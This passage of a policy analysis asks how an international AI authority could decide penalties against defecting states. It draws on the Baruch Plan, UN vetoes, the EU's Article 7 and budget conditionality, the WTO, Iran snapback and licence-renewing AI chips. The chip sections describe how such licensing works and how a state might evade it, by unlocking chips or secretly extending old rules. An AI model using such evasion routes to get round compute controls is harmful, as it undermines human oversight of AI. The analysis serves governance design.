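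Together, the two conditions for signed orders require n to be at least 3f + 1. With a threshold of 6 or 7, nine states can tolerate two that misbehave in any way. Tolerating three would require a tenth state and a 7-of-10 rule.

The conditions are stricter than an AI authority needs, because they assume that the same states might either refuse or double-sign. A defector's allies would have good reason to refuse and could defend refusing as an honest judgement, but a state that signed two contradictory orders would leave proof of its bad faith. If we consider refusals and double-signing separately, a 5-of-9 rule can act despite four refusals but has no protection against even one double signer, since two groups of five may have only that state in common. A 6-of-9 rule can withstand three refusals and two double signers, but as the voting figures showed, it stops a defector with three allies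 only about half the time.

A larger membership eases this conflict. With 27 states, a 15-of-27 rule also withstands two double signers, and it would approve a justified penalty 90 per cent of the time even if nine states always refused. But the most powerful states might not accept only one vote in 27. *Robust and Automated Reconfiguration of Byzantine Wide-Area Replication* (2026) extends the overlap condition to weighted votes, where n is the total number of votes and f is the number that misbehaving members control. If a state with a third or more of the votes defected, n would be less than the required 3f + 1, and no threshold could meet both conditions.

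## When the accused state has a vote

In the first attempt to put a dangerous technology under international control, the states most able to break the rules also had vetoes over any punishment. The obvious fix is to bar the accused state from voting on its own case, and governments have tried it at the United Nations and in the European Union.

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. A new authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once the controls were working.

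Baruch wanted the treaty to set penalties in advance for offences such as having a bomb or obstructing the authority. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all agreed. His speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), asked for an exception to this rule for atomic energy alone: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements."

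Baruch's main reason was that there would be too little time for a long debate about what to do. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb. But the authority would put plants in many countries, and a government that seized one could have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal. Walter Bedell Smith (1946), the US ambassador in Moscow, reported that it would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. The United States would give up its bombs in stages as controls took effect, but the Soviet Union wanted a ban before it would negotiate controls.

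Gromyko rejected the American plan outright at a closed meeting on 24 July. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) points out that the authority would have decided by majority vote, outside the Security Council's control, and that the United States could count on the majority. An authority without a veto would have looked to the Soviet government much like the captured inspectorate described earlier.

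On 31 December 1946, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The proposal then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and it had failed by early 1947.

It is unclear how much the veto clause contributed to the Soviet abstention. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* attributes the abstention to Soviet unwillingness to give up the veto, but the Soviet Union's stated reason was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. Dean Acheson, whose committee had overseen the report that Baruch built on, thought the clause about punishment added nothing useful and would almost certainly prevent Soviet acceptance. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war with it, whatever the voting rule.

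The clause gave the Soviet Union a good reason to refuse the Baruch Plan, but Soviet documents suggest it would probably have refused anyway. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The historian David Holloway thinks Stalin would probably have wanted one even if the Americans had been more open with him during the war.

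*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a related warning drawn from the episode, Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that a proposal locking in one country's technological lead will not look fair to its rivals. An AI treaty that froze countries' current technological ranking and abolished vetoes would repeat both features the Soviet Union objected to.

### When a Security Council member must abstain

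The UN Charter contains a recusal rule. Article 27(3) requires nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes for any non-procedural decision, with no permanent member voting against. It also provides that "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting" on decisions under Chapter VI and Article 52(3).

Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, lets the Council investigate a dispute and recommend terms, but not impose them. Article 52(3) concerns settlement through regional organisations. The abstention rule does not apply to Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and military force.

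| Type of decision | What the Council can do | Can an accused permanent member block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Set its agenda, invite speakers | No, because no member has a veto |
| Chapter VI | Investigate, recommend a settlement | No, if the abstention rule is followed |
| Chapter VII | Impose sanctions, authorise force | Yes |

A permanent member therefore keeps its vote when the Council is considering punishment, even though it loses it when the Council is giving advice. According to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014), a member must abstain when the decision is substantive and falls under one of the two provisions, a dispute exists, and the member is a party to it. An accused state can contest any of these conditions, for example by calling the matter a "situation" instead of a dispute, or by describing itself as a concerned neighbour rather than a party.

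Members have largely stopped applying the abstention rule. Opinio Juris' *The Curious Article 27(3) of the UN Charter* (2008), written when Russia and Georgia went to war in August 2008, gave a vote from 1960 as its latest example of an abstention. Argentina abstained in that vote, which was about Israel's capture of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann on Argentine soil. *The Procedure of the UN Security Council* records that Australia and Ukraine called for the rule's revival in 2014. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that deplored its invasion of Ukraine.

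Lawfare's *Must Russia Abstain on Security Council Votes Regarding the Ukraine Crisis?* says the abstention is obligatory in theory but voluntary in practice, because the major powers have been unwilling to press each other to comply. Each may expect to be party to a dispute one day. A recusal rule needs someone outside the vote to apply it, such as a court or a presiding officer with clear instructions, and the Council has no one in that role.

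### How Russia ended the Syrian investigation

The abstention rule does not cover a member that protects an ally. In August 2015 the Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism to establish who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The UN ran it with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the worldwide ban. Russia, the Syrian government's main ally, voted to create the mechanism.

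At that point nobody knew whom the investigators would blame. They later held Syrian government forces responsible for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. Russia then rejected their findings and, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*, insisted on substantial reforms before the work could continue.

The investigators' mandate was due to expire on 17 November 2017. The Council voted four times on renewing it.

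| Date in 2017 | Draft | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | Renewal | 11 | 2, including Russia | 2 |
| 16 November | US draft, renewal for a year | 11 | 2, including Russia | 2 |
| 16 November | Russian draft, reintroduced by Bolivia | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 17 November | Japanese draft, renewal for 30 days | 12 | 2, including Russia | 1 |

The October veto came two days before investigators were due to report on a sarin attack that had killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia argued that the Council should read the report first. The report blamed the Syrian government, and Russia objected that the team had not visited the site. The team had stayed away because it considered the visit too dangerous, but it had other evidence. UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons* counted the veto of 16 November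 as Russia's tenth on Syria since the war began.

Japan then offered a compromise. Security Council Report (2017) describes a draft that would have extended the team's mandate by a month while the UN secretary-general proposed changes to its structure and methods that reflected members' views. Twelve members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it too, and the mandate expired the same day.

Russia's proposed reforms won only four votes in the Council, but Russia did not need them to pass because the investigation would end unless the Council renewed it. If the mandate had been permanent, Russia would have needed nine votes to end it, and the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed the attempt.

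Recusal would not have changed the result. The investigators had accused Syria, which had no seat on the Council, and Russia could have said it was not a party to any dispute. A wider rule might also have excluded an accused state's allies. But the United States, Britain and France supported some of the Syrian government's opponents, so Russia would have asked for their exclusion too.

Other governments moved the investigation to a body without vetoes. In June 2018 the OPCW's members, who can decide by a two-thirds majority, gave the organisation the power to identify attackers. In 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote there. But only the Security Council could impose sanctions binding on every country.

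### Why great powers have vetoes at all

In June 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China made a serious case for the veto in a joint statement on voting in the Council. They argued that nobody could expect the permanent members, who would bear most of the burden of enforcing peace, to act on a decision they had opposed. They also argued that the veto had to apply to many early steps, because a step such as an investigation could start a chain of events that ended in enforcement.

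The UN's founders also feared that great powers would leave. The United States never joined the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and Japan and Germany both announced their withdrawal in 1933. The League could still pass resolutions about those two countries but had lost much of its influence over them. All five permanent members have stayed in the UN, partly because it cannot order sanctions or force against them.

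The strongest part of the defence is that a veto can prevent a war between major powers. In 1950 the Soviet delegate was boycotting the Council over who should occupy China's seat, so he could not veto its recommendation that members help defend South Korea. Communist China, which did not have the seat, later sent its army into Korea to fight an American-led force under the UN flag. If both sides had nuclear weapons, a war like that could be far worse than the violation that caused it.

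This is a good argument for a veto over military force. It is a much weaker argument for a veto over the Syrian investigation, since naming the user of a chemical weapon obliges nobody to attack. Russia's position on the Council also did not prevent the United States from firing missiles at a Syrian air base in April 2017 without the Council's approval. An AI authority could reasonably require the consent of every nuclear-armed member before an air strike on a data centre but still publish an inspection report without that consent.

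### Two accused states in the European Union

The EU has a stricter form of recusal. Article 7 of its founding treaty deals with members that violate basic values such as democracy and the rule of law, and the accused government has no vote at any stage.

When one of the EU's 27 members is accused, 21 of the other 26 governments, the required four-fifths majority, can find a clear risk of a serious breach and send the state recommendations. Before the state can lose any rights, the leaders of all 26 must agree that a serious and persistent breach exists. A large majority of governments can then suspend some of its rights, including its vote in the Council of the EU, where ministers decide on laws and sanctions.

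Excluding the accused state from the vote works against a lone violator. In January 2016 Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, said that his country would never support sanctions against Poland. The European Commission, the EU's executive, began the sanctions procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament began it against Hungary in September 2018. The Polish government then promised to vote against sanctions on Hungary. Neither state could vote on its own case, but each could rely on the other to vote against sanctions.

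The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele proposed in 2016 that the EU proceed against Hungary and Poland together, so that neither could use its vote to protect the other. The treaty takes the vote only from "the Member State in question", and it was unclear whether that phrase could cover two states at once. The tactic would also have failed if a third government had voted against the sanctions. In January 2024, soon after Poland had elected a government hostile to Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, the Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, said he would not agree to strip Hungary of its rights.

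The promises of protection do not fully explain the Council's inaction. It would have taken six governments to block a formal warning, yet the Council never adopted one against either country. It had held eight hearings on Hungary by May 2025, according to European Movement Ireland (2025). The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Flash Report on the Article 7 Procedure* (2026) notes that these hearings led to no recommendations, although the procedure allowed them. In November 2025 the Parliament voted 415 to 193 for a resolution deploring the lack of decisive action. Many governments were evidently reluctant to condemn a fellow member even when no single ally could block a warning.

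Elections had more effect than the procedure. The Commission closed the Polish case in 2024, after Donald Tusk's coalition had replaced the accused government. Agence Europe's *With exception of Hungary, EU Member States welcome end of ‘Article 7’* reported that Hungary objected to the closure at a meeting of ministers that May, while every other member welcomed it.

Hungary's case was still open in early December 2026, eight years after it began. Péter Magyar's Tisza party had defeated Orbán in April, winning 141 of the 199 seats in parliament. Genovese (2026) explains in *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary* that the European Parliament needs a two-thirds majority to withdraw its complaint, and that the new government had not repealed a law restricting children's access to material about homosexuality and gender transition. On 7 December, Euronews' *Socialists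 put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) reported that Socialist members wanted further reforms and that the question had become entangled in talks about reshuffling the Parliament's posts. Neither case reached sanctions.

### Freezing money by qualified majority

The EU had more success with a rule that lets the accused state vote. Since 2021 the Council has been able to suspend payments to a member whose breaches of the rule of law put the EU's money at risk. This budget-conditionality rule requires a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Blocking a suspension takes at least four governments, so Hungary could vote on its own case and still lose, even with Poland's help.

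| | Article 7 sanctions | Budget conditionality |
|---|---|---|
| Does the accused state vote? | No | Yes |
| Can one ally block the penalty? | Yes | No |
| Most severe penalty | Loss of voting rights | Loss of EU funds |
| Used against Hungary? | No | Yes, from 2022 to 2026 |

In December 2022 the Council suspended about €6.3 billion in EU funds for Hungary. The suspension lasted almost four years. The Orbán government made some reforms, but not enough to end it. After Magyar took office in May 2026, his government amended more than 100 pieces of legislation, strengthened the anti-corruption watchdog and tightened the rules on conflicts of interest. On 13 October the Council released €4.2 billion, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). Most of the remaining €2.1 billion or so had probably expired, because the EU cancels money that stays frozen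 for too long.

The freeze gave the new government a strong reason to act quickly. It is hard to know how much the freeze contributed to the change of government, because Hungarian voters had many other complaints after 16 years of Orbán. The rule also covers less than Article 7, since a government can restrict the press or a minority's rights without endangering the EU's budget.

Hungary could also bargain with the vetoes it still had over other EU decisions. In late 2020, Hungary and Poland held up the EU's long-term budget and pandemic recovery fund, which needed unanimity, until other leaders agreed to delay using the conditionality rule. In December 2022, Hungary dropped its opposition to an €18 billion loan for Ukraine and a minimum corporate tax as part of a settlement that reduced the planned €7.5 billion freeze.

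A year later, on the eve of a summit about Ukraine, the Commission released €10.2 billion that it had withheld from Hungary under separate conditions. Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) noted that Hungary had already tied its decisions at the summit to its EU funds. The Commission said it released the money because Hungary had met the conditions on judicial reform. In February 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court concluded that the Commission had not properly explained its decision or dealt with Hungarian laws that could undo the reforms (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). The timing shows why a veto over one subject can weaken enforcement in another, though it does not prove that the Commission gave in.

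### Recusal in an AI authority

Under unanimity, recusal would let an AI authority act against a lone defector but not against one with an ally. Under a fixed threshold, recusal would not help even against a lone defector, because a rule that requires six of nine signatures would still require six from the other eight states, whether the accused refused to sign or was barred from signing. For recusal to help, the treaty would have to lower the threshold whenever it excluded a member.

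It would also have to define the accused more precisely than the Charter defines a party to a dispute, because a company from one country might train a model in a second country with money from a third. One workable definition would cover both the state where the data centre stands and the state where the developer has its headquarters, so that neither could vote. An independent panel could apply the definition instead of the accusers.

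The harder problem is that the members most able to train a dangerous model in secret are also the most powerful. The United States and China have the leading AI developers, and many other governments depend on one of them for defence, trade or technology. Either country, if accused, would probably find at least one government willing to refuse consent on its behalf.

The strongest members would also be harder to punish after losing a vote. A country that imports all its chips would need the authority's licences much as Hungary needed the EU's money. The United States has far more ways to retaliate. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could in principle cut off its supply of new chips and chip-making machines, but Taiwan relies on American support against China and the Netherlands is an American ally. China already makes some of its own AI chips, so it would need the licences less.

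A treaty could drop the unanimity requirement for milder penalties, as the EU did with its budget, but keep it for military action. The United States and China might accept this more readily than losing their vetoes entirely. But if either defected and the majority could only refuse it new chip licences, it could keep training with the chips it already had.

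## Rules under which action goes ahead unless enough states object

Even with recusal and lower thresholds, the accusing side still has to collect the votes. Any government that hesitates, abstains or misses the deadline helps the accused state, whatever it thinks of the evidence. A treaty can reverse this default, so that when key-holders disagree or say nothing, an action goes ahead on a fixed date unless enough states object. Opponents can still stop a bad decision, but they have to collect the votes to do so.

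### What silence is worth

Reversing the default changes the outcome only when some states neither approve nor object. Suppose that, among nine states, one rule requires five approvals for a penalty and another lets the penalty go ahead unless five states object. If four approve, three object and two say nothing, the first rule blocks the penalty and the second lets it through. If all nine voted for or against, both rules would give the same result.

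The earlier figures for a 5-of-9 rule assumed that three states always refuse to act against a defector and that each of the other six approves a justified penalty with probability 0.9. Suppose that when one of the six fails to approve, it is as likely to stay silent as to object. If five objections are needed to block the penalty, the chance that it goes ahead rises from 89 to 97 per cent.

Reversing the default also makes it more likely that an innocent state is punished. Suppose each of the nine members wrongly approves an unjustified penalty with probability 0.2, as before, and stays silent with probability 0.05. The risk of punishing an innocent state rises from 2 to 5 per cent. If governments are less attentive and each stays silent with probability 0.2, the risk is 27 per cent. A reversed default therefore moves a system from never towards always, and the shift is largest when many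 members would rather not take a position.

Existing treaties differ in how hard they make it to object. The nuclear test ban treaty is included for contrast because it keeps the usual rule that action goes ahead only if enough states approve.

| Decision | Votes needed | Deadline | If nobody votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | 31 of 41 council members to stop it | 12 hours | The inspection goes ahead |
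| Nuclear test-ban inspection | 30 of 51 council members to approve it | 96 hours | No inspection |
| World Trade Organization ruling | Every member present to reject it | 60 days, or 30 after an appeal | The ruling stands |
| Return of UN sanctions on Iran | 9 of 15 Security Council members, with no veto, to keep them lifted | 30 days | Sanctions return |

### Inspecting a suspected weapons site

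Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory. The head of the OPCW, which oversees the convention, checks that the request is complete and starts preparing at once. The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. The Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, has 12 hours to call off the inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members vote to, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Its discussions must not delay the team.

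Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in this decision. Recusal helps the accuser here, unlike under a fixed approval threshold. Stopping the inspection still takes 31 votes when both states sit on the Council, so the accused needs 31 of the other 39 members to vote against it. If any nine of them stay silent, the inspection goes ahead.

The convention has several protections against misuse. A request must include the information behind the suspicion, and inspectors must work in the least intrusive way that is still effective. The inspected state may shield equipment and data unrelated to chemical weapons, and may wait up to 108 hours after the team arrives before letting it inside the perimeter. Afterwards the Council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection, and can consider making that state pay some of the cost.

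The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty makes inspections much harder to approve. Its Executive Council would have 51 members, and at least 30 would have to approve an inspection within 96 hours. Absence has the same effect as a vote against, so 22 members could block an inspection by staying away. Earlier drafts required a simple majority, but China obtained the higher figure late in the negotiations.

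The test-ban treaty requires Council approval to start an inspection but reverses the default once inspectors are on the ground. They send a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of the whole Council votes within 72 hours to end it. Drilling for radioactive samples needs separate majority approval. If the Council finds a request frivolous or abusive, it can charge the requesting state for the costs and suspend its right to request inspections.

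The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, so nobody has used its procedure. The treaty needs ratification by 44 named states, and several, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The chemical weapons procedure has been available since 1997, but as far as public records show, no government has requested a challenge inspection. The voting rule strongly favours the accuser, so it is very unlikely to be what deters requests. A government that makes a request may have to expose its intelligence sources. If the site has been cleaned out by the time the inspectors get in, their report will embarrass the accuser and help the accused. The accused can also retaliate with a request of its own.

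Governments have chosen less confrontational methods instead. The convention lets them ask another state for clarification, which it must provide within ten days. After the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, Britain invited OPCW experts to collect and analyse samples in England and did not request an inspection in Russia. The right to demand an inspection may still discourage some cheating, but without a record of requests it is not possible to judge how much.

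### Trade rulings that every member would have to reject

The World Trade Organization (WTO) makes it about as hard as possible for members to block a dispute ruling. Under the earlier trade system, adopting a ruling required consensus, so the losing government could block it. Under the WTO's rules, in force since 1995, a ruling is adopted unless every member present agrees to reject it. The winning government would have to agree too, so adoption is practically automatic.

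The same reverse consensus applies to setting up the panel that hears a case and to authorising retaliation. If the loser does not comply, the winner may suspend trade concessions, usually by raising tariffs. The treaty limits the harm from a bad decision in other ways. The loser can appeal on points of law and has a reasonable period to comply. Retaliation must match the damage the winner suffered, and the loser can ask arbitrators to check the amount.

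The weakness was that the drafters did not apply reverse consensus to appointments to the Appellate Body, which heard appeals. Filling a vacancy required an ordinary consensus, so any government could block it. The body had seven members serving four-year terms, and three of them had to hear each case. The United States blocked one reappointment in 2016 and every appointment from 2017. By December 2019 the body had too few members to hear a new appeal, and the last member's term ended in November 2020.

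This also kept many of the rulings from taking effect. Other members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can appeal to a body with no judges and leave the case unfinished. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing a dispute with the European Union over its ban on exporting nickel ore.

Besides complaining about lost cases, successive American administrations objected that the Appellate Body had created obligations WTO members never agreed to, treated its earlier decisions as precedents and missed its deadlines. Under the old system, a government could block the adoption of reasoning it considered wrong, but reverse consensus removed that protection. Three quarters of the members could in theory override an interpretation, but they have never done so. Blocking appointments was one of the few strong checks that a single dissatisfied member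 had left.

The blockade was still a disproportionate response, since it stopped appeals in every dispute, including those that did not involve the United States. But the blockade suggests that removing a veto over individual decisions can push a powerful member towards attacking the institution. In 2020 the EU, China and other members agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration. This restored a final ruling for disputes between those members, but the United States did not join.

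### Using the veto to restore sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal lifted UN sanctions on Iran in exchange for limits on its nuclear programme. Russia or China could have vetoed any later proposal to bring the sanctions back, so Western governments wanted a way to restore them without a new resolution. Security Council Resolution 2231 provided one, known as snapback.

A party to the deal could start the process by notifying the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance. If no member proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one. The old sanctions returned unless the Council adopted the resolution by the end of the thirtieth day. Any permanent member could veto it, so a single government could bring the sanctions back.

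This gave Iran little protection against an unjustified accusation. According to the UN's account of a September 2025 Council meeting, the British representative said the process required only a participant's notification. No independent body had to confirm the breach. But only parties to the deal could send a notification, which left 30 days for diplomacy, and the power to do so expired on 18 October 2025. Restored sanctions also would not apply retroactively to contracts signed while they were lifted.

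The restriction to parties mattered in August 2020, when the United States tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal. It argued that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disputed this, the Council's president declined to act, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. A rule that lets one state start an automatic penalty therefore needs to state clearly who may start it, or states will argue about standing instead of the evidence.

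France, Germany and Britain started the process on 28 August 2025. In their letter, described in Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), they cited a stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. They had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Their power to start the process was due to expire within weeks, which probably encouraged them to act.

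South Korea, which held the presidency, introduced the required draft on 8 September. On 19 September the draft received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal and the resolution by six months, but their draft failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

No state needed the reversed veto, because both drafts received only four of the required nine votes. It still shaped the negotiations. Even if Russia and China had persuaded five more members, any one of the United States, Britain and France could have defeated the resolution.

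### Sanctions that two powers would not recognise

Russia, China and Iran rejected the procedure in a joint letter on 2 September 2025. They argued that the Europeans had lost the right to use it by siding with the United States after it left the deal, keeping some of their own sanctions and skipping earlier steps for settling disputes. In their view, all the UN sanctions ended for good on 18 October. Most Council members held that the sanctions were back and binding on everyone.

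Snapback had also revived a committee of all fifteen Council members to oversee the sanctions, with a panel of experts to investigate violations. The committee, which works by consensus, held no meetings in the period up to early June 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). The UN secretariat had proposed eight experts for the panel and the United States had proposed an update to the sanctions list, but neither was approved, apparently because Russia and China objected.

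Because Russia and China would not accept that the revived committee existed, the Council could not agree on who should chair any of its committees in 2026. The United States, as Council president in March, served as acting chair and tried to deliver a report on the revived committee's work. By August the deadlock had lasted a record eight months, as Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*.

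It circulated the report under a "no objection" procedure, in which silence counts as consent. Russia and China objected, which was enough to stop it. Treating silence as consent does not prevent a veto if one objection can block the action, so the number of objections required matters as much as the default.

The Council could still hold its meeting, because no member has a veto over procedure. Russia forced a vote on the agenda, which passed with eleven in favour, two against and two abstentions, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). Overcoming an objection to the experts would have been much harder, because their appointment needed every member's agreement.

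The panel's mandate ended in September without any members ever having been appointed. The committee had no fixed term (The Citizen, *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*), but the panel needed a resolution to continue. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension that eleven Council members supported. Nichols (2026) confirmed in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the Council had been unable to agree on appointments all year.

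The sanctions themselves did not need renewal. They still froze Iranian assets and banned arms deals, as Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) noted, but Russia and China, two of the most powerful members, did not consider themselves bound by them. The United States accused Russia of sending Iran attack helicopters in January 2026 in breach of the restored sanctions, according to a VOA editorial. The American deputy ambassador said Russia and China had ended the monitoring to suppress reports about their own conduct. Russia maintained that the panel had no legal basis because snapback had been illegal.

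The return of sanctions also did not restore nuclear inspectors' access to Iran's uranium. In September 2026 they still could not verify what had happened to the stockpile, a problem that began after Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The two countries attacked Iran again in February 2026, so the effect of the sanctions is hard to separate from that of the war.

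After the veto, the United States said it would stop trying to set up the panel through the committee and would focus on getting a chair appointed and the sanctions list updated (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). By 1 October it was also seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). A group of governments had already set up their own monitoring team for North Korea after a Russian veto ended the UN's North Korea panel in 2024. Such a team can publish evidence, but governments that reject its authority can dismiss it as partisan.

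### Protecting more than the single decision

Snapback and reverse consensus both worked as designed. Russia and China could not use a veto to stop sanctions from returning under snapback, and a government that lost a trade case could not block the ruling under reverse consensus. Opponents then targeted decisions that still required agreement, such as a judge's appointment or an expert panel's mandate. Russia had earlier ended the Syrian chemical weapons investigation in the same way.

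An AI treaty could extend the reversed default to these supporting decisions. Inspectors could stay in office until members agreed on replacements, and last year's budget could continue if nobody approved a new one. Inaction would then be unlikely to leave the authority without staff or money, but a captured inspectorate would also stay in office and keep getting paid. Members would therefore need a separate power to remove the inspectors or shut down the authority.

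Refusal to carry out a decision is harder to fix with a voting rule. The Security Council relies on each country to freeze assets and stop shipments. An AI authority would have an advantage over the Council if it issued chip licences itself, or if chips stopped working when nobody renewed their licences. It would not if it had to ask a reluctant member to cut off another member's cloud computing. Inspectors still could not enter a data centre that the host government had decided to guard.

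An inspection rule might let any of nine members name a data centre and submit evidence to an independent panel, which would reject requests with no factual basis. Inspectors would arrive 48 hours later unless six members objected, with neither the accuser nor the accused voting. A refusal of new chip licences would be harder to impose. It might follow a published inspection report and take effect after 14 days unless four of the nine members objected, with the accused allowed to vote. It could lapse after six months unless inspectors confirmed that the breach continued. A defector with two allies would be one objection short of blocking it. On the assumptions used above, with each state silent 5 per cent of the time, a justified refusal would succeed against such a defector about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent if six states had to approve it. The risk of an unjustified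 refusal would rise from 0.3 to 1 per cent, which the members might accept because they could reverse the penalty.

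## Chips that stop unless states renew permission

Designers could build a default rule into AI chips. A chip that needed fresh permission every few days or months would stop working whenever the states responsible for renewing that permission failed to act.

### Why silence works better than a signal

A chip that needs renewed permission to run stops when communication breaks down, so it fails safe in the nuclear sense. An owner who blocks the permission only stops their own chip, and nobody can forge permission without the private key. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, rejects the alternative of sending an order to stop, because nobody can reliably get one to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from outside signals and off the internet. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, add that the owner controls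 what information reaches a chip and can block the order.

Petrie's design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each chip. Each block controls a simple function that the chip cannot do without, such as a piece of its addition circuitry or a switch that routes data. The block performs this function only while it has some allowance left. Renewal has four steps:

1. The block generates a random one-time number, and the chip's owner passes it to whoever grants permission.
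2. That authoriser uses its private key to sign a licence for that number.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry and adds to its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops working until a new licence arrives.

The one-time number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers up, so nobody can save an old allowance by switching the chip off. To run the chip without permission, someone would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100.

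Petrie mainly considers how to stop a private group with about $1 billion from secretly unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Stopping a government that unlocks them openly is a more ambitious goal for the design. An AI authority would have to plan for that case, since a defecting state would have the chips in its own buildings and might have helped to make them.

The signing keys create a small always/never dilemma. If someone destroyed every copy of a key, the chips that depend on it would stop permanently, and anyone who stole a copy could license those chips without limit. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to cooperate before anyone can sign. Backups make it less likely that a key is lost, but they give thieves more places to steal it from. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from a lost or stolen key.

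The length of a licence involves a similar trade-off, because shorter licences would make enforcement faster but accidental stoppages more common. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, so that a broken connection does not stop legitimate work. If they lasted three months instead, and the other states decided at a random point in that period not to renew a defector's licence, the defector's chips would keep running for another six weeks on average.

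### Rules that every major state signs

Petrie leaves open who should grant permission. In their work on jointly governed chips, Aarne and Petrie describe one way for states to share that power. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that would check the chip's work against rules that are the same for everyone. States would change the rules by signing a software update.

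In the basic scheme, a small group of major states or blocs would act as approvers, and manufacturers would put the approvers' public keys into each chip during assembly. Smaller states could join together as one approver. Every approver must sign each new update. An update expires after a fixed time, such as three months, and the chip then locks unless its owner has installed a newer one. If the approvers cannot all agree on a replacement, a majority can extend the life of the current update.

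Updates expire because some owners would otherwise keep the old rules. States could ask owners to prove which version they are running, but an owner might install the new version, prove it and then go back to the old one. Engineers could prevent this, but a state might then delay its own update until its rivals had installed theirs, so that only it could still do what the new rules forbid. Aarne and Petrie suggest a lifetime of about a month for the first versions, so that engineers can fix bugs quickly. Later versions could last longer, unless AI changed so fast that the rules needed frequent revision.

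Because every approver must agree to a new restriction, the one most willing to take risks sets the level of safety. Suppose two states would ban any kind of training with a 1 per cent chance of disaster, but a third would accept up to 5 per cent. The states will not agree on a ban until the third thinks the chance of disaster is above 5 per cent. Adding more approvers cannot make the rules stricter and may make them looser. It also slows negotiations, but it would make it harder to use the system for one group's political aims.

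A supermajority could pass restrictions faster, but Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto to protect themselves against hostile coalitions. A state could also protect itself by holding a blocking minority, which is n − k + 1 votes rather than the n − k they give.

States might still accept a supermajority, or even want one to stop a single state from becoming too powerful, if they were unsure which of them would end up in the minority. That uncertainty seems unlikely to last in AI, where governments already have a good idea of who is ahead.

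### Hostages and double signatures

Without the third part of the scheme, any approver could stop every chip in the world by refusing to sign the next update. It could use that threat to demand almost anything from the others. The threat would be strongest from a state that had secretly unlocked its own chips.

Letting other approvers extend the old rules removes this threat but allows a different kind of cheating. If one signature is enough for an extension, then after all the approvers have signed a stricter update, one of them could secretly extend the old rules and use them in some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed.

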